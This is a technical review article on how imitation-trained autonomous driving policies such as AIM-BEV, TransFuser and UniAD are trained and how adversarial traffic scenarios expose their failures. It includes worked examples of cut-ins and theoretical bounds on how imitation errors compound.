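# Imitation-trained driving policies as test targets: how learning from expert demonstrations shapes failures under adversarial traffic

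## How imitation-trained driving policies and adversarial traffic tests work

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded demonstrations. In self-driving research, the expert is a human or programmed driver, and the system is a driving policy, which turns observations of the road into a planned path or control commands. The idea predates modern deep learning; ALVINN, an early neural network, mapped road images to steering commands. Imitation is still the main source of training signal for policies that plan from sensor data, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

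An adversarial traffic test places an imitation-trained driving policy in simulated or real traffic and steers another road user to make the policy's vehicle crash. The policy under test is called the victim policy, its vehicle is the ego vehicle, and the other road user is the adversary. Interpreting a crash requires knowing how the policy learned to drive and what limits the adversary had to respect.

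### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it is ordinary supervised learning. Given $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\ell$ measures how far its output lies from the expert's. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give squared error as the typical choice of $\ell$ for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. Collisions appear nowhere in the formula. They matter to training only in so far as the expert avoided them.

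For example, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, trained a small policy called AIM-BEV to attack it with generated traffic. They had an expert program drive through CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded the policy's inputs at each moment along with the path the expert then took. *Supplementary Material for KING* reports 91,000 demonstrations from 12.6 hours of driving, or about two per second. The policy receives a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down picture of 192 by 192 cells at five cells per metre, with one layer each for road, lanes and other road users. It also receives a goal location, which is a point on the route at least 7.5 m ahead, and a flag for red lights. It outputs four waypoints, which are positions on the ground plane spaced half a second apart.

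Training then adjusts the network so that its waypoints $w_t$ move towards the expert's waypoints $w_t^*$. The error is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences along both axes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \lVert w_t - w_t^{*} \rVert_1 .$$

Suppose the expert brakes at 3 m/s² from 10 m/s on a straight road, but the network predicts a steady speed. The network's waypoints lie 5, 10, 15 and 20 m ahead, while the expert's lie 4.6, 8.5, 11.6 and 14 m ahead. The loss on this sample is 11.25 m, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Hanselmann and colleagues ran 350 passes over the data. They also rotated half of the samples by up to 20 degrees so that the training data would include situations in which the car points the wrong way and has to return to its lane.

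The last step is a controller that turns the waypoints into steering and speed commands. AIM-BEV uses two PID controllers, which correct an error according to its present size, accumulated sum and rate of change. One steers towards the midpoint between the first and second waypoints. The other doubles the distance between those two waypoints to get a desired speed, and slows the car if it is going faster. In the braking example, the expert's waypoints give a desired speed of 7.75 m/s. The policy therefore has no separate brake output, and the car slows when the waypoints are closer together. The third and fourth waypoints account for more than four fifths of the loss in this example, although the controller does not use them.

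*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach to train a policy that plans from sensor data, and adds four side tasks to the training, including depth prediction and vehicle detection. The deployed system also contains hand-written rules. If the car has stood still for 55 seconds, it creeps forward, because policies trained on long waits in traffic may otherwise never set off again. A laser-based check stops the car from creeping when something is in front of it. Tests therefore evaluate the learned network together with its controller and any hand-written rules, and not every crash comes from the network.

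### Human drivers and privileged experts

AIM-BEV and TransFuser are trained to imitate a privileged expert, a program that reads the simulator's true state, including other vehicles' speeds and current controls, which the trained policy may not receive. In the KING version, the expert follows a planned route at 4 m/s, or 5 m/s in junctions. At each step, it predicts the positions of all vehicles within 30 m as if each vehicle kept its current throttle and steering, looking 1 s ahead on open road and 4 s ahead in junctions. If the predicted outline of its own vehicle overlaps that of another, it sets its target speed to zero.

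Chitta and colleagues trained TransFuser on 228,000 frames labelled by an expert program closely related to this one. On Longest6, their benchmark of 36 long routes in dense traffic, the expert hit 0.28 vehicles per kilometre and TransFuser hit 2.45.

nuScenes, a public dataset of urban drives on real roads, supplies the other kind of expert. Here the label for each frame is the path that a human driver went on to take. Guan and colleagues point out that such a path is one driver's response to one history of interactions. Once the policy has strayed from it, even slightly, the recorded future may be neither feasible nor desirable.

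The programmed expert can drive any new scene on demand, including dangerous ones, whereas a log doesn't record what the driver would have done if the car in the next lane had swerved. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) attack and retrain planners built on nuScenes logs, so they had to compute an escape path geometrically for each dangerous scene and use it as the label.

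The weakness of a privileged expert is that it acts on information the student lacks. When it brakes for a car hidden behind a lorry, a camera-based student has nothing in its images to explain the braking. Guan and colleagues therefore treat driving well and demonstrating well as separate qualities, and think a slightly conservative expert with realistic sensing may teach better than a flawless one that knows everything. They cite LEAD, a 2026 method that designs the expert around what the student can observe. Some of what looks like poor imitation may come from demonstrations that no policy could have copied using only the student's observations.

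### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test feeds the policy fixed recordings and measures how far its predicted path lies from the expert's. The next frame always comes from the recording, whatever the policy predicts. In a closed-loop test, the prediction moves the ego vehicle, and the simulator computes the next observation from the vehicle's new position. If a policy drifts 20 cm to the left every second, each recorded frame in an open-loop test puts it back in the middle of the lane, but in a closed-loop test it is a metre off after five seconds.

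Open-loop scores are easy to compute and reproduce, and they make up much of the published evidence for camera-based planners. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, object that the recordings used for these scores come from experienced drivers in safe, normal conditions, so the test never puts the policy anywhere an experienced driver would not have been. Guan and colleagues add that a policy can score well by extrapolating the ego vehicle's motion while making little use of the images.

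NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real sensor logs, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It projects the planned path a few seconds ahead and scores it for collisions and progress, but the surrounding traffic does not respond. Adversarial tests can also be open loop. Challenger, which Seyam and colleagues use as one of their benchmarks, renders video of a vehicle passing close to the ego vehicle's recorded path and checks the policy's predictions against that path. A collision predicted this way is weaker evidence of failure than a crash in closed loop, where the policy can correct its error at the next step or make it worse.

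### The policies and environments that recur

KING attacks two driving policies, AIM-BEV and TransFuser. AIM-BEV plans from the true positions of everything in its grid, so none of its crashes can come from a missed detection. TransFuser plans from camera images and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and combines them using transformer attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the inputs influence one another. Hanselmann and colleagues attacked a public version of TransFuser that has one front camera, whereas the 2022 journal version has three cameras.

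Research in this area often uses four camera-based planners, mostly trained and tested on nuScenes. UniAD computes dense bird's-eye-view (BEV) features and organises detection, tracking, mapping, and motion and occupancy prediction to support the final plan. VAD represents lanes and road users as vectors instead of a dense grid. SparseDrive uses a sparse representation of the scene, which *Divide and Merge* (2025) contrasts with UniAD's dense features. DiffusionDrive generates several candidate trajectories by removing noise step by step, a technique borrowed from image generation, and follows the one it scores highest.

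All four learn mainly from recorded paths. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) presents a successor to DiffusionDrive that adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) because, according to the paper, imitation gives incomplete supervision for the different candidate trajectories.

Vision-language-action drivers plan their driving with models that process images and text together. EMMA writes its plan as text, and SimLingo, tested in CARLA, ties language to driving actions.

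CARLA renders artificial towns with a game engine and lets the experimenter control every vehicle, but its images look like those of a video game. nuScenes contains camera, LiDAR and radar recordings, and on its own it supports only open-loop tests. nuPlan runs closed-loop simulations in which the planner receives a map and the past positions of other road users but no images. HUGSIM, the simulator of Zhou and colleagues, rebuilds real drives from nuScenes and three other datasets as three-dimensional scenes and renders what the cameras would record from new positions. It offers more than 400 scenarios over about 70 sequences. Some of its traffic follows a standard car-following model, and some follows an attack planner that drives aggressively towards the ego vehicle.

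These differences limit which victims a study can use. SparseDrive needs camera images, so it cannot run in nuPlan as it stands, and AIM-BEV needs a perfect map of its surroundings, which only a simulator or careful annotation can provide. When a study compares two victims, their environments and the kinds of expert they learned from therefore often differ too.

### What counts as an adversarial traffic test

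Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, describe adversarial generation as a search for scenarios $x$ that minimise $Q(x, \pi)$, a measure of how well the victim policy $\pi$ performs. In a traffic test the search runs over the motion of other road users. Writing $u$ for the adversary's controls at every time step, the problem is

$$\min_{u}\; Q\big(x(u), \pi\big) \quad \text{subject to physical limits on } u \text{ and on the motion it produces.}$$

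Adversarial traffic tests depend heavily on the limits placed on the adversary. In Seyam and colleagues' method, the search chooses one acceleration and one steering angle per time step and feeds them to a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front and one rear wheel, so the adversary cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. Extra penalties keep steering, acceleration and jerk within realistic ranges, and keep the adversary on the road and clear of third parties. The rest of the test setup stays the same. For example, *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) replaces a few ordinary road users with learned adversaries but does not change the planner under test, the map, the vehicle model or the collision checker.

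Studies differ on whether the adversary responds to the ego vehicle during the test. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) generates the adversary's motion anew at each time step from recent positions, so the adversary can follow an ego vehicle that swerves. KING's search adapts the adversary to the ego vehicle, but the finished scenario replays a fixed trajectory. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained policy can therefore escape some fixed scenarios by driving a little slower or faster overall, without getting better at avoiding collisions.

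A traffic test checks whether a policy responds to an unusual manoeuvre that, in principle, it observes correctly. Attacks on perception instead corrupt the policy's input. Ding and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers optimise the shape of an object on a car's roof until LiDAR detection misses the car, or add false points to a laser scan. In traffic tests of camera-based policies, the observation may not be correct, because the images have to be produced. Zhou and colleagues report that video-generating models still suffer from inconsistencies over time, so a policy that fails on such a video may be failing because of the flicker. AIM-BEV avoids this problem because its grid comes directly from the simulated positions.

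A physically possible scenario can still be unfair, because a car can pull out so late that no driver could avoid it. Researchers therefore ask whether a scenario is solvable, meaning that some feasible ego trajectory avoids the collision.

### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s when a car enters its lane with its rear bumper 12 m ahead and holds a speed of 4 m/s. The gap closes at 6 m/s, so if the ego vehicle doesn't brake or steer, they collide after 12/6 = 2 s. This is the time-to-collision, which Ding and colleagues define as the gap divided by the difference in speed.

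The ego vehicle need not stop. It has to shed 6 m/s before it has used up the gap. With a gap $g$, a speed difference $\Delta v$ and a reaction delay $\tau$, the constant braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\,\tau)}.$$

Braking at once takes a gentle deceleration of 36/24 = 1.5 m/s². After a delay of 1 s, only 6 m remain and the required deceleration doubles to 36/12 = 3 m/s², which is firm but well within what a car can do on a dry road. After 1.5 s, it rises to 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. These values bring the cars to the same speed just as they touch, so in practice a driver would want to brake somewhat harder.

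The scenario is therefore solvable, and a crash in it is evidence about the policy. How comfortably it passes depends on the criterion. Hanselmann and colleagues keep a scenario for retraining if their privileged expert finds a safe way through. Seyam and colleagues require a trajectory that clears the adversary by 4 m after a reaction delay of 1 s, and they reject 15% of their attacks because no such trajectory exists. If the 4 m is measured between bumpers, only 2 m of the gap would remain for braking here, and keeping that clearance by braking alone would require 9 m/s², about as much as tyres can deliver. The same cut-in would pass the stricter filter only if there were room to swerve.

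It is harder to tell what the crash shows about the policy. AIM-BEV's grid records where other cars are at one instant but not how fast they are moving. A car 12 m ahead produces the same grid at 4 m/s as at 10 m/s, though only the slower car requires braking to avoid contact. Whatever it learned in training, the policy can respond to the difference only as the gap shrinks. The demonstrations may add a further delay. On open road, the privileged expert checks for collisions only 1 s ahead. In this cut-in, that forecast would first show an overlap when 6 m remain, though this is an extrapolation because the expert normally drives at 4 or 5 m/s. The KING version has a second check, based on braking distance, that might trigger sooner. A policy that copied the forecast rule without error would start to brake 1 s after the car came in, and would then need the full 3 m/s².

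## Why researchers test imitation-trained policies

Researchers have run adversarial tests against imitation-trained networks, reinforcement-learning agents and hand-written planners. The choice of system matters because a crash can be evidence about imitation only if the system learned by imitation, and because some systems crash far more easily than others.

### Which policies the studies attack

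KING attacks two driving policies, AIM-BEV and TransFuser, both trained by imitation. Hanselmann and colleagues chose them to represent two lines of end-to-end driving research, one that uses a human-readable intermediate representation of the scene and one that does not.

Other studies tested planners that were not trained by imitation. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, introduce STRIVE, which uses a learned model of traffic motion to keep its dangerous scenarios plausible. They designed it to make any given planner fail, and the one they attacked followed hand-written rules. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adv-BMT*, choose a collision first and then work backwards to predict how the adversary reached it. They tested the resulting scenarios only on agents trained by reinforcement learning, and list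 this as a limitation.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source system that they call production-grade Level 4, meaning it should drive without human supervision under defined conditions. Engineers wrote its planning logic as a hierarchy of 14 scenes, such as an unprotected right turn, with stages and tasks below each. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. They used patches that mislead the camera rather than traffic manoeuvres, but they explain in detail why they chose these agents.

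| Study | Victim | How the victim learned | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | AIM-BEV and TransFuser | Imitation of a privileged expert | Most end-to-end driving research uses imitation; the two victims take different inputs |
| Rempe and colleagues | Rule-based planner | No training; hand-written rules | The method should work on any given planner |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent in the MetaDrive simulator | Reinforcement learning | To create challenging training environments for such agents |
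| Kim and colleagues | Baidu Apollo 7.0 planner | No training of the planning logic; hand-written scenes and stages | Open source and production-grade |
| Wong and colleagues | NEAT, TCP and Rails | Machine learning; the study sorts agents by inputs and outputs, not by training method | Public code and weights behind a common interface |

Early researchers in this area paid little attention to how the policy they were testing had learned to drive. They started from the problem that proving safety on the road is impractical, since by one estimate it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* uses that estimate to argue for carefully designed simulated scenarios.

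In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) cite a similar figure. They tested an end-to-end deep-learning policy on a simulated highway, treating it as a black box that received sensor data from the simulator and returned driving commands. They used imitation learning to train the surrounding cars to copy recorded highway traffic, but rejected plain behaviour cloning because it performs poorly in situations missing from the recordings.

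They also differed from KING in aiming to estimate how likely an accident is in normal traffic. They sampled dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrected for the oversampling. This produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain random sampling. The method needs no access to the policy's internals, so it also works on commercial products. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used the same approach on openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, and described their test as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

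### What makes these policies convenient

The simplest reason to test imitation-trained policies is that they are so common, as Hanselmann and colleagues pointed out in 2022. This is a good reason, but it skews the published record. If most policies available for testing learned by imitation, most published failures will come from those policies, even if policies trained another way would do no better.

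Public weights make tests less work to run and easier to repeat. Wong and colleagues found nine Leaderboard agents with open code, many of them with trained weights, and so avoided building their own. Because the weights are frozen, another team can run a new attack on the same network. Some systems that aren't trained by imitation are also publicly available. Apollo's code is public, and Ding and colleagues note that SafeBench, a testing platform, supplies reinforcement-learning agents with trained weights. Public agents can also become outdated. The ones Wong and colleagues considered date from 2019 to 2023, and newer methods don't always come with code that others can run.

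Knowing the training data helps researchers judge whether a policy failed in a situation it was never trained on. AIM-BEV learned from an expert driving among CARLA's standard background cars, which follow simple behaviour models and produce little variety, so a car that swerves towards the ego vehicle is almost certainly unlike anything in the demonstrations. If the training set were private, an outside researcher could not tell whether it included such a car. Researchers with access to the data still have to search it for similar manoeuvres, and they can do the same for a reinforcement-learning agent if its training environments are public.

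A neural planner can also supply gradients, which show how a small change in the adversary's steering or acceleration would change the outcome. In KING's simulation of AIM-BEV, Hanselmann and colleagues could trace that effect through the victim's input, network and reaction, but with a fixed computing budget they got better results by leaving the victim out of the gradient. KING calculates only how the adversary's controls move the adversary. The victim still drives and reacts in each simulation, but the search doesn't calculate how its reaction would change. The same shortcut works on TransFuser, where the camera rendering prevents the full gradient calculation.

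Gradients are a weak reason to prefer a neural victim in traffic tests. STRIVE, for example, gets gradients for its rule-based planner from a stand-in model of the planner. Gradients matter more to Wong and colleagues, who optimised their patches through each agent's network weights. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the victim's own gradients will become more useful as policies become harder to defeat.

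For researchers who want to know why a policy crashed, a better reason to test one trained by imitation is that they can retrain it. KING combines the old demonstrations with the expert's solutions to adversarial scenarios and continues training the policy on both. Since the network and the loss stay the same, an improvement suggests that missing data contributed to the crashes.

Reinforcement-learning agents can train directly in the new scenarios, without an expert to label them. Researchers can diagnose hand-written planners more directly. Kim and colleagues traced 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo to 15 root causes and patched four of them, which eliminated those four problems with no apparent side effects. AIM-BEV has no faulty line of code to patch, so retraining is the closest equivalent.

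### Weak victims make attacks look strong

An attack's success rate depends on the policy being tested as well as the search method. Even random search finds crashes against AIM-BEV, so a high success rate against it need not mean that the search method is effective. A scenario that makes one policy crash also may not work against another. For example, Ding and colleagues note that an adversary trained to hit one vehicle may pose no danger to another that takes a different route.

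The weakest possible victim is one that cannot react. Adv-BMT constructs its collisions against the ego vehicle's recorded path, and Liu and colleagues report a collision in 100% of cases, compared with 47% to 58% for three earlier methods. STRIVE's evaluation also includes a victim called Replay, which repeats a recorded drive.

The result is different when a policy drives the car instead of a recording. In 100 scenes with Adv-BMT adversaries, agents trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary recorded traffic had a collision rate of 30%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the scenes differ and the agents completed only 60% of their routes on average, so some may never have reached the adversary. Still, an adversary's success rate against a recording is not evidence about any driving policy.

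Some publicly available driving planners fail even without an adversary. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several of them in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real drives. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. UniAD scored zero in 349 of 433 scenes. It left the road or its route in 236 of those, and had an at-fault front collision in 65. The researchers resampled the camera images to match UniAD's training set-up, but the unfamiliar scenes may still explain part of the result.

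Researchers who attack a planner this fragile need a control run with the adversary behaving normally, so that they don't blame the attack for failures that would have happened anyway. Wong and colleagues ran such a control, and all three agents drove both test routes without an infraction when the patches were absent.

Their results also show that testing a network on its own can exaggerate an attack. Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three agents. Patches designed to steer it off course changed the paths that the TCP and NEAT networks predicted, but the cars kept to their routes. Both agents have a controller and GPS-based rules that can override the network. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the attack succeeded. NEAT held its course even without the rules, probably because of its controller. According to Wong and colleagues, TCP's GPS rules alone make steering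 attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the CARLA town they used.

### Research checkpoints and cars on the road

Wong and colleagues know of no deployed system that uses the agents they attacked. They mention this in their ethics discussion as a reason to think the work does little harm, but it also limits what their results can show about products. They acknowledge that platforms such as Apollo and Autoware are closer to real vehicles, but say these are much harder to use because researchers must assemble their own driving system and scenarios.

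Engineers in industry see some value in such tests. Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established car company for their review *From Research to Practice*, published in May 2026. Five of the practitioners rated 12 open questions and gave the highest scores to two about end-to-end systems: how the architecture changes how to test them, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers then screened 1,389 papers and presented 17 to the practitioners, 16 of them on generating critical scenarios.

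The practitioners found most of the methods relevant. One paper describes an attack on an end-to-end driving system in CARLA that used a patterned patch on a pedestrian's clothing. The practitioners recognised the problem because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians. They also valued scenarios near the limit of what a car can handle, where differences between systems are easiest to see.

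The practitioners' doubts were mostly about the scenarios and tools. They questioned whether some generated traffic was realistic, and whether changes to individual pixels correspond to anything a camera would record. Many of the company's own scenarios exist only as logs that engineers cannot freely modify, which makes search methods hard to adopt. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. It would presumably need to test every method against the same policies, since success rates against different policies are hard to compare. One practitioner comment, that the company is working on planners trained by reinforcement learning, suggests that imitation-trained policies alone would not be enough.

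Products differ in how much they learn from human driving. Apollo's planning logic is hand-written. openpilot is closer to the research models. Gao and colleagues describe a recent version as a production Level 2 system, which assists the driver but requires constant supervision. Its vision network learned from a large collection of real-world driving data, and another network produces the planned path, but their description doesn't establish how closely that path imitates human drivers. The weights are public, but researchers can't tell from them which cut-ins or near misses were in the training data, so they lose one of the main advantages of testing a research model.

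A product can also be a misleading test target if the test takes it outside its intended use. Gao and colleagues ran openpilot, with its weights unchanged, in the same AlpaSim scenes as UniAD. It scored zero in 247 of 433 scenes, but the test included tasks it was not built for. Openpilot can keep its lane and follow another car, but it cannot turn at intersections. On HUGSIM, it had the best collision score of the seven policies compared and the worst route completion, at about 22%. Gao and colleagues explain that it often stalls, which makes its safety scores look better.

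The researchers adapted openpilot into Lao Siji, a policy that can follow a route. They kept openpilot's rule-based controller for following other cars, which limits speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. At-fault front collisions ended about 15 of the 433 runs with this limit and 76 without it. A cut-in tests this part of the system, which an attack on the planned path alone would miss.

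## Theory: what the training objective leaves unconstrained

Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over situations that the expert encountered. Once the policy drives on its own, it can encounter different situations for two reasons. Its own mistakes can take the car somewhere the expert never went, such as half a metre over the lane marking (policy-induced shift), or other road users can do something that nobody did in the recordings (traffic shift).

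An adversary creates traffic shift directly, and policy-induced shift may follow if the ego vehicle reacts badly. Most of the theory covers only policy-induced shift and assumes that the policy will drive in the same world where the expert gave the demonstrations.

### How small errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. A drive lasts $T$ steps. At each step the policy's action either matches the expert's or does not, and $\varepsilon$ is the average probability of a mismatch in the states that the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane.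 Writing $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

For simplicity, assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert and the policy start from the same position in the same traffic, they pass through the same states and incur the same costs as long as they choose the same actions. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a mismatch at step $t$ in the expert's states, so that $e_1 + \dots + e_T = T\varepsilon$. The probability that they have diverged by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. After they diverge, the training error no longer constrains the policy's actions, so the proof assumes the worst case, an extra cost of 1 at every step. Summing over $T$ steps bounds the expected extra cost by $T \times T\varepsilon$.

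For a drive of 80 steps, or 40 seconds at two decisions per second, and an error of 0.001, the bound is $80^2 \times 0.001 = 6.4$ extra costly steps. In the worst case, the policy gets the first step wrong in 8% of drives and never recovers, which adds 0.08 × 80 = 6.4 costly steps on average. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy still never recovers, the average is about 3.2. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the cost grows as $T^2\varepsilon$, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

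The 6.4 is a number of costly steps, whereas most adversarial tests count crashes. If a test records at most one collision per drive, each drive can add at most 1 to the count, and the same argument limits the increase in the collision rate to $T\varepsilon$, or 8 percentage points. The number of costly steps can grow quadratically because a policy can keep adding them after its first mistake.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

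A policy that drifts towards the kerb needs training examples of what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues collect these examples with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. They first train a policy on the expert's own drives, then let it drive, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add these labelled states to the dataset, retrain on all the data, and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that does best in validation. The expert can share the driving in early rounds, when the policy is still poor, but in practice it often worked best to let the policy drive alone after the first round.

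The guarantee for such a policy depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Suppose the policy's error is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, and that one wrong action, followed by expert driving for the rest of the trip, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

With $u = 1$, the bound for the 80-step drive is 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 extra costly steps, compared with 6.4 for plain cloning. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover, the bound is 0.4. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 6.4. An adversary tries to create this last case. Half a second before an impact, the expert may be unable to recover from one wrong action, so the guarantee is weakest in the states these tests target.

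Comparing 6.4 with 0.08 also assumes the same $\varepsilon$ for both methods, but DAgger's may well be higher because it has to fit the expert's behaviour over a wider range of states. DAgger also needs an expert who can label the states the learner reaches, as a programmed expert can. Ross and colleagues used a human expert to teach steering in a racing game, where DAgger beat earlier methods, but the drivers who recorded nuScenes aren't available to label new states, such as a camera view from the wrong side of the road.

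### When cloning does better than the bound, and when it does worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain cloning can do much better than its reputation. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how improbable it considered the expert's action. Given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each ($H$ plays the role of $T$ above) and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can choose from, the classical analysis and theirs put the extra cost at the order of

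$$\frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

respectively.

Counting whole drives instead of steps removes one factor of $H$. Two policies that agree throughout a drive visit the same states. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, so an error measured on the expert's drives also applies to the learner's. The logarithmic loss controls this probability directly, and the probability falls in proportion to $1/n$ however long the drives are.

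The improvement depends on three conditions. First, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as driving networks normally do. Second, the expert must be deterministic, which can hold for a program but hardly for a fleet of human drivers. If the expert's behaviour is random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $H^2$. Third, the learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour. Where all three conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, improves on cloning across every problem, although Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in particular cases.

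In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. In a simple car game with obstacles, the gap grew only slightly. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could always represent the expert's behaviour. A camera-based policy copying a privileged expert does not have this advantage.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object to the idea of a "mismatch" itself. Steering is continuous, so a network fitted to examples will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and an all-or-nothing count treats 2.01 degrees as a mistake when the expert steers 2.00. They show that a learner's average distance from the expert's action can fall in proportion to $1/n$ while its all-or-nothing error stays at 1. Putting $\varepsilon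 = 1$ into the classical bound gives 6,400 extra costly steps in a drive of only 80, so the bound is uninformative. The 0.001 in the example above therefore can't be read off AIM-BEV's training loss, which measures the distance between waypoints in metres.

For continuous actions their own result is much less comforting. They construct control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and in which small disturbances die out by themselves. Even so, any learner restricted to smooth, simple policies has, on at least one of these problems, an extra cost of at least a constant times

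$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error that a good learner can reach on the expert's data and $c$ is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 50 at 80 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The difficulty arises because the demonstrations fit two different systems equally well, each with its own expert, and the expert for one system destabilises the other. A learner that copies closely enough to match the data will go wrong on one of them.

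In a simulation of one such problem, ordinary cloning drifted badly, and over time applying no control did better than every learned policy. A diffusion policy, which works on the same principle as DiffusionDrive, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight planned actions between observations helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning avoids the problem when the expert's data cover a wide enough spread of states. The rotated samples in AIM-BEV's training add some of this spread, at least in the car's heading.

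It is unclear how much of this applies to cars. The construction depends on the system's response to its controls being unknown to the learner, but engineers know quite well how a car responds to its steering wheel, and many driving policies leave the last step to a hand-written controller. Other drivers' responses are much less certain. Carrying out several actions without new observations also seems a poor remedy in adversarial traffic, since a car could cut in during the second or so between observations.

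### Traffic that the demonstrations do not contain

None of the guarantees so far covers an adversary that appears only at test time. Because $\varepsilon$ is measured on ordinary traffic, a policy can have a very low $\varepsilon$ and still be wrong about every dangerous encounter.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of steps that belong to critical interactions, and let $e_c$ and $e_o$ be the policy's error rates in critical and ordinary steps. The total error is

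$$E = q\,e_c + (1-q)\,e_o .$$

Suppose critical interactions make up 0.03% of driving steps, and the policy is wrong in all of them and in 0.1% of other steps. Its total error rate is 0.0003 × 1 + 0.9997 × 0.001, or about 0.13%. If it handled every critical step correctly, its error rate would be about 0.10%. Now suppose an adversary makes half of all steps critical. The same policy's error rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 50%.

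| Share of steps that are critical | Total error if wrong in all critical steps | Total error if wrong in one critical step in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.130% | 0.106% |
| 50% | 50.05% | 10.05% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to a usable driving policy. It also shows why an adversarial search is a harsher test than a random sample of dangerous traffic. An adversary that learns which fifth of the critical states the policy can't handle can stage only those, which raises the error back to about 50%.

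The 0.03% comes from Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of unusual scenes from Waymo's vehicles. Their automated filter selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, which leaves roughly 0.03%. Seyam and colleagues cite the figure as the share of driving time taken up by safety-critical interactions. It is good enough as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is a share of miles, and the scenes include roadworks, animals and furniture on the road as well as cut-ins. Interactions like those an adversary stages should therefore be rarer still, unless the filter missed many of them. However, cars move slowly through roadworks and busy junctions, so the share of time is probably higher than the share of miles.

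At that rate, AIM-BEV's 12.6 hours of demonstrations would contain about 14 seconds of critical driving, or 27 of its 91,000 samples. A distance-based loss gives large errors more weight than small ones, but not enough to make up for how rare these samples are. If the network missed by 10 cm at each of the four waypoints in ordinary frames (a loss of 0.4 m) and by a total of 11.25 m in critical ones, as in the earlier braking example, the critical frames would still supply less than 1% of the average loss.

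A large network may fit all 27 of those frames almost perfectly despite their small share of the loss. It would then have to generalise from them to every cut-in an adversary can devise, and a validation set with the same proportion of such frames would hardly show whether it had succeeded. Giving rare samples more weight in training helps only if the recordings contain suitable ones.

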